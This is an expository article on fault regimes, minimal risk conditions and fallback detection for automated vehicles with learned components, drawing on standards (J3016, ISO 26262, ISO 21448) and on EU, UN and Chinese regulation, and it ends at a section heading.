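# Graceful Degradation, Minimal Risk Conditions and Fail-Operational Design with Learned Components

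## Background: safe states, faults and the ways a system can fail

Graceful degradation is the ability of a machine to keep operating safely, with reduced performance, after part of it has failed. How much a machine needs this ability depends on what happens if it stops. A railway signal that loses power shows red, and the train stops. An aircraft cannot stop safely in midair, so something must keep flying it even if its flight control loses power. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz divided computer-controlled machines roughly this way. According to Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2022), Kopetz called a system fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state, and fail-operational if it keeps up at least a minimal level of service despite the failure.

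A car falls in between. It can stop, but cutting the power at highway speed is a poor way to do it, because something has to steer, brake and watch the road for some seconds, and the place where the car stops may be dangerous. The driver does this work in an ordinary car, but computers have to do it in a self-driving car. Much of what they do depends on learned components, which are parts whose behavior comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians.

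### Faults, failures and functional insufficiencies

A fault is an abnormal condition in a part that can cause the part to fail. A failure is the resulting loss of intended behavior. *Road vehicles* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines both terms. It is the first part of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. A cracked solder joint behind a camera is a fault, and the camera fails if the picture drops out, which may happen months later or never. Faults can be permanent, transient or intermittent. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, explains that intermittent faults can occur when a component is about to break down. A failure can be a reduction in ability as well as a complete loss, according to the notes in *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a reference page from the software maker Ansys.

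ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, such as those from programming errors. It is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger arises only when the system departs from it. It therefore does not cover a detector that works exactly as designed and still misses a pedestrian.

For that case ISO (2022) published a separate standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". Its central term is "functional insufficiency", which means a shortcoming in a system that has no fault. The shortcoming may be in the specification, as when nobody listed an uncommon road sign and the car cannot handle it, or in the technology, as when a sensor has limited range or a classifier limited accuracy. Either kind can lie dormant until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. In one of ISO's examples,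 an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for the vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the classifier's weakness, and the triggering condition is the sign as it appeared to the system at that moment.

Learned components are especially prone to functional insufficiencies. Engineers can check a hand-programmed part against a written specification, but they cannot specify what every pedestrian looks like, so they train a network on examples. The network still produces an answer when it is given an image unlike those examples, and that answer may be wrong even though the processor and memory work correctly and every self-test passes. The introduction to ISO 21448 names machine learning as a case where these problems are particularly relevant. The standard also concedes that functional insufficiencies could be called a kind of systematic fault. It is still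 practical to keep the two apart because their remedies differ. Repairing or replacing a part does not remove a weakness that the replacement shares.

*The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of disengagements, which are instances where automated driving ended during supervised road tests. Faults accounted for 14% of them and functional insufficiencies for 69%. These figures are a poor guide to how often either cause would injure someone in service, because a disengagement is not a crash and the test vehicles had a driver on board. They do suggest that a fallback plan designed only for hardware failures would not have covered most of the disengagements.

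More testing before release helps, but Hanselaar and colleagues doubt that it can remove every insufficiency. Each strange situation on the road is rare, but there are so many different ones that together they make up a significant part of daily driving. They cite a study of pedestrian detection whose opening figure shows the improved system at work and, apparently by accident, a partly hidden pedestrian it missed. They conclude that unknown insufficiencies will remain in any finished design, so a highly automated car needs some way to cope with them while it drives.

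### Safe states

The goal of any such means is a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Risk here combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. A safe state can therefore carry some risk, and in ISO's definition the limit depends on what society finds morally acceptable in the context. Stolte and colleagues say they take an engineer's view of this, and they note that a lawyer might demand no risk at all.

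ISO 26262 ties the safe state to an operating mode that follows a failure. The broader definition drops that link, so it also applies to a healthy system, such as a car cruising normally down a clear road. It also distinguishes being safe from being stopped. Hanselaar and colleagues observe that a car standing in the fast lane of a highway is not in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues therefore do not count the minimal risk condition, the stable stop that ends a trip that cannot or should not continue, as safe by definition. Its safety depends on where the car stands and what the traffic around it can do.

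### The driving task, its limits and who takes over

The standard vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. It defines the driving task as everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning maneuvers, and signaling. The task excludes choosing the destination and the route. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

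Almost every ADS is designed to work only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The boundary of an ODD may also be unclear in practice. For example, a highway system that needs visible lane lines can handle a short stretch of worn paint by using its map or following the car in front, and it is still within its ODD. If the lines stay hidden for longer, the system has to give up the driving task.

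The definition in ISO 21448 also includes conditions of the driving system itself, such as its computing and sensing capabilities. On that reading, a car can leave its ODD because a sensor has lost part of its range, even if the road and the weather have not changed.

A fallback is the planned response to a failure or to leaving the ODD. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and for present purposes the important boundary runs between levels 3 and 4:

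- At level 3 the ADS drives within its ODD, and a person performs the fallback. SAE International calls this person the fallback-ready user. The person need not watch the road but must respond when the ADS issues a request to intervene. If a radar sensor fails, for example, the ADS makes the request, slows down and goes on driving for several seconds while the person takes over.
- At level 4 the ADS performs the fallback as well. In SAE International's example, a driverless vehicle in a city center suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help. A passenger can sleep through all of it.

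Some level 3 systems can also stop on their own, for example when there is a clear shoulder next to the lane. They remain at level 3 because they cannot guarantee such a stop everywhere in their ODD. The level describes what the designers intend, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. A feature that occasionally needs a remote person to perform the fallback is level 3, even if it drives with nobody on board. Level 5 systems also perform the fallback automatically, but have no ODD limits.

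J3016 and ISO 21448 differ on when a fallback should start, and the difference matters for learned components. J3016 lists a system failure that affects driving and an exit from the ODD. ISO 21448 adds the detection of a functional insufficiency or of potentially hazardous behavior. A pedestrian detector that performs badly on an ordinary street in good weather does not clearly meet either J3016 condition, because nothing has broken and the car is still within its ODD. ISO 21448 covers this case, but only if the car detects the problem.

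### Five ways to respond to a fault

Terms for what a system does after a fault have been used inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues cite 22 publications on automated vehicles that used terms such as fail-operational and fail-safe without defining them. Publications that did define them disagreed. In several, a fail-operational system keeps a core function running just long enough to reach some defined state, and then stops. One required full function up to that point. In others, normal operation continues without stopping. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper from a group of carmakers and suppliers, required only that the fault not lead to a safety-related situation.

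Authors also used "fail-safe" inconsistently. Most meant a system that moves to a defined state when something fails, but two writers on nuclear safety meant a system "designed not to fail", even though the International Atomic Energy Agency document they cited defines the term in the usual way. Such differences can cause trouble if, for example, a carmaker orders fail-operational steering from a supplier and one of them means steering that lasts for the rest of the trip, while the other means steering that lasts until the car has pulled over.

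Stolte and colleagues remove the overlap by applying four criteria in a fixed order. Let $f$ be the combination of faults present in a system at a given time. The criteria are:

1. whether there is any fault, that is, whether $f$ is non-empty;
2. whether the system can maintain a safe state despite $f$;
3. whether it still provides its specified functionality, meaning what it does for its surroundings;
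4. whether its available performance $p_a(f)$, meaning how well it does so, reaches the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ expected of a fault-free system.

The operability $o(f)$ combines the criteria on safety and functionality into one quantity. It equals 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its functionality, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its functionality, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. Five regimes follow from this definition.

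| Regime | Fault present? | $o(f)$ | Performance | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | 1 | $p_a \geq p_{nom}$ | Works normally and safely |
| Fail-operational | Yes | 1 | $p_a \geq p_{nom}$ | Works at its normal level despite the fault |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | 1 | $p_a < p_{nom}$ | Does its job safely, below its normal level |
| Fail-safe | Yes | 0 | None required | Ends its function and moves to a well-defined, safe condition |
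| Fail-unsafe | Yes | −1 | Irrelevant | Cannot maintain a safe state |

The line between fail-operational and fail-degraded is stricter than in much earlier usage. Kopetz's "minimal level of service" would now usually count as fail-degraded, as does limp-home mode, in which a car with an engine fault continues its trip at reduced speed. Nominal performance is what the application requires, which may be less than the system's maximum, so a system with spare capacity can lose some of it and still be fail-operational.

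Stolte and colleagues also insist that a regime describes how a system responds to a particular combination of faults. Calling a whole system fail-operational without qualification implies that it withstands every combination, so a single exception makes the label false. The number of combinations grows quickly, and 20 distinct faults that can each be present or absent give more than a million. Car engineers commonly simplify the problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, but then the label doesn't cover two faults occurring together.

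*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) extends the terms to cars with a remote driver, where the failure of interest is a radio link that weakens or drops out.

### One fault at two levels

The same fault can put a part in one regime and the car around it in another. For example, a computer that finds vehicles and pedestrians in camera images might check its own hardware and shut itself off when it detects a fault. Engineers call such a part fail-silent because it produces no output when it fails, rather than wrong output. This helps because the rest of the car can work around missing data much more easily than around plausible but false positions.

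A car might have this computer, A, and a second one, B, that can take over the whole job. If A develops a fault $f$ and switches off, its function ends in a well-defined condition that endangers nobody because B is working, so $o_A(f) = 0$ and A is fail-safe. The car's perception still has the range and reliability its specification requires, so $o(f) = 1$ and $p_a(f) \geq p_{nom}$ for the car, which is therefore fail-operational.

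If only B changes, the car's regime changes even though A behaves exactly as before. If B cannot see as far, so the car has to drive more slowly, the car is fail-degraded. If B can only guide the car to a safe stop, the car is fail-safe. If there is no B, the car is traveling blind and is fail-unsafe. A is still fail-silent in that last case, but it is no longer fail-safe, because whether a silent part is in a safe state depends on what surrounds it.

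Stolte and colleagues leave "fail-silent" out of their taxonomy. They argue that earlier authors never clearly distinguished it from "fail-safe", and that a part that should always be active conveys information when it goes silent. The term is still useful for describing how a part such as the camera computer behaves on its own, before anyone knows what car it will go into.

Their worked example is a steering system with two electric motors, in which a faulty motor applies no torque. If the other motor can supply the full torque the application needs, the steering is fail-operational. If it supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. In another example, the software that normally drives an automated car can no longer maintain a safe state, so it is fail-unsafe. A separate emergency-stop function then brings the car to a safe stop, which makes the driving system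 as a whole fail-safe.

All of these cases begin with a fault. Suppose instead that computers A and B are both working perfectly, run the same neural network, and both miss a person half hidden behind a parked van. A has no fault to detect, so it does not shut off, and B has the same blind spot. The car is still operational by the criteria in the table. That classification is consistent only because Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is adequate and the technology's limits are fully described, and because they start from a fault-free system that always maintains a safe state. Those assumptions are doubtful for a learned component. Stolte and colleagues named the extension to functional insufficiencies as future work.

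## What counts as a minimal risk condition

A minimal risk maneuver (MRM) is the driving that brings a vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC). Published definitions of the MRC broadly agree that the vehicle ends up stationary. They leave open where it may stop, how much risk may remain, and whether an automated driving system (ADS) that has lost half its sensors must meet the same standard as a fully working one. Whether a driverless taxi that stops in a live traffic lane with its hazard lights on has reached an MRC depends on how these questions are answered.

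### The definitions word by word

In the 2018 revision of SAE International's J3016, a minimal risk condition is the result of a fallback. Either the user or the automated driving system can put the vehicle in this condition, and the purpose is to lower the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be completed". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, quotes this definition and points out that it gives no criteria for judging whether a particular stop is acceptable. The 2021 revision specified a "stable, stopped" condition and replaced "completed" with "continued". "Continued" suits a car that waits out a storm in a parking lot and then drives on, because that car does complete its trip.

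*Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body BSI's vocabulary of automated driving, first defined the term in January as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Under a literal reading, a car stopped on a highway shoulder would not qualify if it could have reached a safer parking lot at the next exit. By June, BSI had adopted wording close to J3016's, under which the stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash.

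The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, has separate definitions for the minimal risk maneuver (MRM) and the minimal risk condition (MRC) that do not quite fit together. It defines the MRC as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". It defines the MRM as a maneuver aimed at "minimising risks in traffic" by stopping the vehicle in "a safe condition", which it equates with the MRC in a parenthesis. The maneuver is therefore meant to minimize risk, but the resulting condition only has to reduce it, even though the regulation also calls that condition safe. The Commission did not change either definition when it revised several neighboring ones in March 2026.

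The UN rules of 2026 keep the abbreviation MRC but expand it as "mitigated risk condition".

| Text | State of the vehicle | Effect on risk | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016, 2018 | A condition, not expressly a stopped one | Reduces the risk of a crash | Trip cannot or should not be completed |
| J3016, 2021 | Stable and stopped | Reduces the risk of a crash | Trip cannot or should not be continued |
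| BSI, January 2020 | A state, not expressly a stopped one | Minimizes the likelihood of a collision | Trip cannot be completed |
| BSI, June 2020 | Stable and stopped | Reduces the risk of a crash | Trip cannot be completed |
| European Commission, 2022 | Stable and stopped | Reduces the risk of a crash | Outside the definition, in the performance requirements |
| UN rules, 2026 | Fully stopped with the parking brake on, according to draft guidance | "Mitigated" | Outside the guidance on end states, in the driving requirements |

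FRAV (2020), the UN working group on functional requirements for automated vehicles, had earlier debated the adjective and chosen "minimal" over "minimum" because the maneuver depends on road conditions and the best available solutions. "Minimum" would have suggested one lowest value. "Minimal" still suggests that very little risk is left, which nobody can guarantee for a car stopped on a highway. "Mitigated" means only that something has lowered the risk, which is all that most of the definitions had required.

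The drafters also replaced the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to table entries listed in *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarizes the documents of the UN vehicle forum. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* shows the same change for the parallel global technical regulation. The new term is a weaker description of the result, but it does not by itself reduce a manufacturer's duties, which come from other clauses.

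### If any stop will do

A definition that requires only some reduction in risk has an awkward consequence for the levels of automation. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, sets it out in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The argument has five steps:

1. At level 4 the ADS reaches an MRC by itself. At level 3 a person may have to do it.
2. Under J3016 the characteristics of an MRC that the ADS achieves vary with the type and extent of the system failure, the ODD and the operating conditions.
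3. An MRC is therefore whatever state a particular ADS can reach in its present circumstances.
4. Any ADS that can stop at all reaches the state that it can reach.
5. So any feature that reliably stops when the human does not respond is a level 4 feature, and nothing is left at level 3.

The conclusion cannot be right, because the standard example of a level 3 feature stops the car if the driver ignores the request to take over, but does not consistently move it to the shoulder.

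The argument depends mainly on step 3. A defender of J3016 could reply that an MRC must reduce the risk of a crash, but this rules out little beyond cases like stopping on a railroad crossing, because almost any controlled stop is less risky than a moving car that nobody is driving. A better reply is that J3016 keeps a feature at level 3 if it can pull over in only part of its ODD, which makes sense only if stopping in the lane is sometimes not enough. Smith accepts that J3016 uses the term in this stricter sense in places. The argument therefore shows that J3016 uses "MRC" in two senses, and that level 3 disappears only if the looser sense applies everywhere.

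### Attainable and expected conditions

Smith's remedy is to name both meanings. The attainable MRC is the state that the vehicle can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected MRC is the state it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, but not those of the ADS. If the attainable condition falls short of the expected one, the ADS has failed. Three cases show the difference:

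- **A broken driveshaft.** The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot physically get to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane, switching on the hazard lights and calling for help is the best that any working ADS could do. The attainable and expected conditions are the same.
- **A blizzard.** Snow suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for human drivers and automated vehicles alike. Stopping in the lane is again both attainable and expected.
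- **A deer strike.** A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the ADS can no longer tell whether the path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, so that is the attainable condition. The wheels, brakes and road are all fine, however, so the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder.

An ADS in the third case should still lower the risk as far as it can. Smith does not think the failure necessarily means the design is bad, since safety engineering assumes that parts will sometimes fail. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but engineers can redesign a car, unlike a human, by adding sensors and putting them in different places.

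The expected MRC gives regulators a minimum standard. The vehicle must stop outside an active traffic lane unless the surroundings or parts of the vehicle other than the ADS prevent it. A manufacturer cannot lower this standard by building a worse ADS. If the main power supply fails and the ADS has no adequate backup, the standard still applies and the ADS fails to meet it. The standard also restores the distinction between levels 3 and 4. The expected condition is the same at both, but the human has to achieve it at level 3 and the ADS has to at level 4.

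The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's 2019 paper classifies some stops differently from Smith's scheme. The consortium sorts stops into two broad categories, "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path", and prefers the former. It also accepts a controlled stop in the lane as a valid MRC when several redundant sensors report conflicting information. Smith would classify that stop as a failure because the conflict arises within the ADS. If an insect swarm disables several sensors at once, the consortium calls the resulting stop a failure mitigation strategy, J3016's term for a stop that the vehicle makes when the ADS is incapacitated, so one stop in the lane can count as an MRC while another that looks identical does not.

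Smith concedes that the proposal has a serious weakness because the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either. One possible test is whether an ordinary car would have the same part, but that doesn't help with a vehicle designed from the start for automation, where all the systems are closely integrated. Smith replies that J3016 already relies on the same line when it assigns failure mitigation to the vehicle rather than the ADS. The problem is therefore not new, but this reply doesn't solve it. The same problem arises in the consortium's example of a car in stop-and-go traffic whose reserve battery runs out before it reaches the side of the road. The traffic blocked the car, but a larger battery would have lasted, and whether the ADS failed depends on whether the battery is part of it.

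Functional insufficiencies are harder to classify because there is no broken part to assign to either side. Suppose heavy rain degrades a pedestrian detector while human drivers carry on at a lower speed. The consortium lists extremely heavy rain among the environmental conditions that can justify stopping in the lane. But unlike Smith's blizzard, which stopped everybody, this rain exposes a limit in the ADS, so on Smith's definitions the expected condition is still a stop outside the lane. That seems safer, since otherwise a manufacturer could blame the weather for any weakness in its perception software. However, someone must then decide how well a working ADS should detect pedestrians in the rain, which is harder than deciding whether a sensor has broken.

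### Ranking the places to stop

Smith also proposed a hierarchy of conditions that might count as minimal risk, depending on the circumstances. It runs from stopping in place to stopping in an active lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a parking lot and, finally, at the entrance of a hospital emergency department. The order cannot be the same for every trip. A hospital entrance is the best place to stop if a passenger is having a heart attack, but going there doesn't help if the car has a flat tire. A narrow shoulder next to fast trucks may be worse than the lane of a quiet residential street.

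*Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* gives an engineering reason for a hierarchy of MRCs. A manufacturer can keep its safety argument manageable by confining it to the ODD, but the argument holds only if the vehicle never operates outside those limits. The MRC is a way to ensure this, because a vehicle about to leave its ODD can stop instead. One kind of stop is not enough, because systems degrade in many ways. Driving to a parking lot requires nearly full driving ability. Moving to the shoulder requires steering and a view of the neighboring lane, while stopping in the lane may require little more than brakes and a rough idea of where the lane goes. A hierarchy lets an ADS that has lost an ability choose the best stop it can still carry out.

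Even the best available stop need not be a safe state, because most of the definitions only compare it with carrying on, while a safe state has to meet a fixed limit. If $r_{\text{stop}}$ is the risk after stopping, $r_{\text{go}}$ the risk of continuing and $r_{\max}$ the highest risk that counts as reasonable, then an MRC needs

$$r_{\text{stop}} < r_{\text{go}}$$

and a safe state needs

$$r_{\text{stop}} \leq r_{\max}.$$

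A car that loses its forward sensors at 110 km/h and stops in the middle lane satisfies the first condition but probably not the second. Smith's expected MRC does not remove this gap, because the car with the broken driveshaft has done all that anyone could expect and is still standing in traffic.

A manufacturer therefore needs some way to judge whether stops in poor places are acceptable across a whole fleet. How often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation all matter. A simple model multiplies them. Let $f_i$ be the number of stops in position $i$ per hour of driving, $h_i$ the expected number of deaths per hour of standing there, and $T_i$ the average time in hours until the vehicle moves or help protects it. The deaths that stopping adds per hour of driving are then

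$$R = \sum_i f_i \, h_i \, T_i.$$

According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the regulation contains an indicative criterion of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another measure if they can justify it. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a manufacturer reserves a tenth of that criterion, $10^{-8}$, for stops in highway lanes, one death occurs for every 2,000 hours that cars spend standing there, and recovery takes half an hour. Each stop then causes $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ deaths on average, so the fleet stays within the reserved share if it makes at most one such stop per 25,000 hours of driving. If recovery takes six minutes, the limit is one stop per 5,000 hours.

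The model probably overstates the benefit of fast recovery, because the most dangerous time is likely the first few seconds after a car stops, before the drivers behind have noticed, and a recovery crew can't shorten that period. The model also counts only deaths from crashes, so it leaves out harms such as delaying an ambulance stuck behind the stopped car. Even so, it explains why stopping in a lane can be tolerable as a rare response to a broken axle but not as the routine response to wet leaves on a camera.

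### What the EU requires

The European rules do not rank stopping places, but they put more duties on the maneuver than the bare definitions suggest:

- The ADS performs an MRM when it reaches the boundary of its ODD, and when a failure in the ADS or another vehicle system prevents it from performing the driving task. For a fault that does not significantly compromise its performance, it only has to respond safely.
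- It slows the vehicle to a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking account of the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure.
- It aims to demand no more than 4 m/s² of deceleration. It may brake harder after a severe failure of the ADS or the vehicle.
- If a failure affects the brakes or the steering, it carries out the maneuver with regard to the performance that remains.
- It signals its intention to the occupants and to other road users, for example with the hazard lights.
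- After a traffic accident it aims to stop and to reach an MRC.
- Occupants must have a means to request an MRM themselves.

At a constant 4 m/s², a car traveling at 100 km/h stops in about seven seconds and 96 meters. This is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road, so drivers behind have more time to react. The European Commission sets 4 m/s² as an aim rather than a hard limit, so a car that has just lost its last working sensor may brake harder.

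The vocabularies differ on how to classify a stop requested by an occupant. The consortium, following the 2018 text of J3016, held that a stop after a passenger presses an emergency button is neither an MRC nor a failure mitigation strategy, because the ADS was not performing a fallback. The EU rules require that occupants be able to request a maneuver, and under those rules the same button can start an MRM.

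The most important phrase, "safest possible place", leaves Smith's question open. It could mean the safest place that this ADS can reach in its present state, or the safest place that a working one could reach. The clause on remaining performance covers brakes and steering but not sensors, which somewhat supports the second, stricter reading for a car in the deer-strike case. The text does not settle the question, and Ciuffo and colleagues offer no official guidance on the paragraph about the MRM and the MRC.

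*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds more definite rules for a narrow setting, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go directly to an MRC if it detects misuse or damage to itself. It need not do so if it only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a temporary positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside.

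China has come closest to setting a legal minimum for the minimal risk condition. Its mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a level 3 system whose user fails to take over must be able to change lanes and must aim for a safe stop at the roadside that does not obstruct traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside stop unsafe. A feature that can only brake in its lane, the standard example of level 3 in Smith's essay, would not meet this rule. However, the exception treats a failed sensor the same as a failed axle, so it accepts the attainable condition where Smith would hold the ADS to the expected one.

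### The UN rules and the unsafe stop

In June 2026, the vehicle regulations forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved two parallel texts. UNECE's proposal *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) became draft UN Regulation No. 185, and its *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) became Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

The two have different legal effects. Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals and was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the agreement on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except for parties that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road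 for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month, which is incompatible with this procedure.

The forum establishes the global technical regulation by vote under a separate 1998 agreement. The regulation does not bind carmakers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each party to the agreement should start a process to bring some or all of the text into its national rules, and a party that decides it cannot do so explains why in writing.

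Neither document prescribes a place to stop. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the approach relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass/fail tests. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* takes the same approach. The requirements establish when a vehicle needs to reach an MRC, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Possible end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking spot. These options are effectively a hierarchy, but the guidance does not specify when a lower one is acceptable.

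The drafters could not agree on whether some vehicles may stop in worse places than others. The UN texts distinguish features that can hand over to a fallback user (ADSF-1) from features whose fallback needs no such user (ADSF-2). An earlier draft explained how the two would differ in reaching an MRC. In April 2026 experts recommended deleting the explanation because the group had not fully explored the differences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS: Proposal to remove explanation for para. 7.3.1.14* (2026). In the same month SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a passage suggesting that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. SAE holds that after leaving the ODD both types must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules. This resembles Smith's view that the expected condition is the same at every level, although the words "aim to" allow for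 an ADS that attempts such a stop and fails.

The more consequential gap is in reporting. Manufacturers must report cases in which an ADS fails to achieve an MRC when it needs one. SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026) notes that this requirement does not cover a vehicle that achieves an MRC in an unsafe location, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe location. The requirement also does not cover conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop. A car that halts just past a blind bend has reached an MRC, so its manufacturer has nothing to report under this heading. This weakens in-service monitoring, the main safeguard of the approach, because an authority that relies on it needs to know how often vehicles stop in bad places and what happens to them there.

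In July the group revised its guidance on such failures. The guidance now also covers an ADS that does not move to a safe state in the way the manufacturer documented in its safety case. A car that follows a poor plan would pass this test, unless the authority had already rejected the plan at approval. The revision also removed provisions about the chosen stopping place. The group postponed to its next phase the question of what to do when that place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved on.

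By September the basic terms were under discussion again. The UK submitted a list of open questions, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, about how to define the MRC, how to assess its risk and what obligations follow it. Canada proposed replacing "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the ADS to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach one. The selection requirement would matter more than the new phrase, because the ADS would have to compare possible stops, and an investigator could later ask why it chose that one. The guidance is due for adoption in March 2027. The group that takes over the work was to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and it has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

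## How a system decides that it must fall back

Before an ADS can look for a good place to stop, it must detect that it needs one. Self-tests and sensors supply signals, monitors compare them with limits, and decision logic determines whether a violation is real and serious and selects a response. The standards leave most of this to the manufacturer. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), which covers minimal risk maneuvers, does not cover the detection methods that trigger them. Schorn (2021) points out in *Fail operational strategies for highly integrated* that J3016 uses phrases like "timely manner" instead of specifying time limits for a fallback.

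### Hardware that tests itself

Computer chips have long tested themselves for faults. A Texas Instruments safety manual distinguishes checks that run all the time, such as trapping an illegal instruction, from checks that software runs at intervals, such as recomputing a checksum over memory. An always-on check can respond almost at once, but a memory test that runs every 100 milliseconds may take slightly more than 100 milliseconds to find a fault. Sensors can test themselves too. *Enabling Fail Operational Behavior and Degradation* describes a design for a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) that has a built-in self-test and can reduce its own performance while running.

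Other checks compare two parts that do the same job. In an example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a system has two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. Any such comparison needs a tolerance because healthy sensors never agree perfectly, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance. It also misses the fault if both sensors drift the same way, since the difference between them stays small. Paired processors allow a stricter comparison. They run the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs at every cycle, so it misses a failure only if both processors fail in exactly the same way.

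None of these tests shows whether a neural network's answer is true. Paired processors that run the same network make the same mistake.

### Checks on the operational design domain

ISO 34503, a standard for describing ODDs, requires a minimal risk maneuver or a handover to a fallback-ready user when the vehicle reaches the ODD border. Brettin and colleagues note that the standard does not directly define "ODD border". The vehicle can easily check some ODD conditions, such as its position on a map or the time on a clock. It has to estimate others, such as how heavy the rain is, and may need a learned component to do so.

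A system that waits until it reaches the limit of its operational design domain (ODD) may fall back too late. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that recognize an approaching limit and reduce the system's functions before normal driving becomes unsafe. The limit can also move as the car's condition changes. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, use the term "restricted operational domain" for the part of the ODD that the car can still handle in its present condition. One monitor tracks the system's health and another tracks the restricted domain. Both send their results to a manager component, which has the system reconfigured to match. A car with a damaged long-range sensor might lose highways from its domain but keep slow city streets, so the same fault would trigger a fallback on a highway but not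 on a slow city street.

An ODD check covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A person lying in the road on a clear day is within the ODD of almost any city system, so the check would not trigger a fallback.

### Monitors of learned components

A car cannot check a network's output against ground truth while driving, so monitors rely on indirect signs that the output may be wrong.

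One sign that a system should fall back is uncertainty in its neural network's output. Monte Carlo dropout estimates this uncertainty by running the same image through the network several times, each time with different, randomly chosen parts switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. Czarnecki's group combined this method with an estimate of the noise in the data, then calibrated the result so that a 95% band around the predicted edge of an object should contain the true edge about 95% of the time. But the calibration relies on data collected beforehand, so the band may be much too narrow in a scene unlike those data.

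Another sign is an unfamiliar input. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary images, tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor treats a large reconstruction error as a warning. Czarnecki lists changes that a car may meet after training, including flies splattered on the LiDAR, a camera that has lost its calibration, a new shape of car and a new pedestrian pose. However, the detector may still handle an unfamiliar image well, and it may fail on one that looks ordinary.

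A third approach compares readings from sensors that have different weaknesses. Camera software can misclassify a picture of a car as a real car, while a LiDAR measures that the picture is flat. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right, and some disagreements are harmless. For example, a simple LiDAR check may register a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle when the camera software correctly ignores it.

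| Check | Can notice | Cannot notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware self-test | A dead sensor, corrupted memory, a processor error | A wrong answer from healthy hardware |
| ODD check | Snow, an unmapped road, excessive speed | A hard case within the listed conditions |
| Uncertainty estimate | An image on which the network's answers scatter | An error made with confidence |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | An image unlike the training data | An error on a familiar-looking image |
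| Comparison of sensors | An error that one sensor makes alone | An error that all the sensors share |

### When the network is confident and wrong
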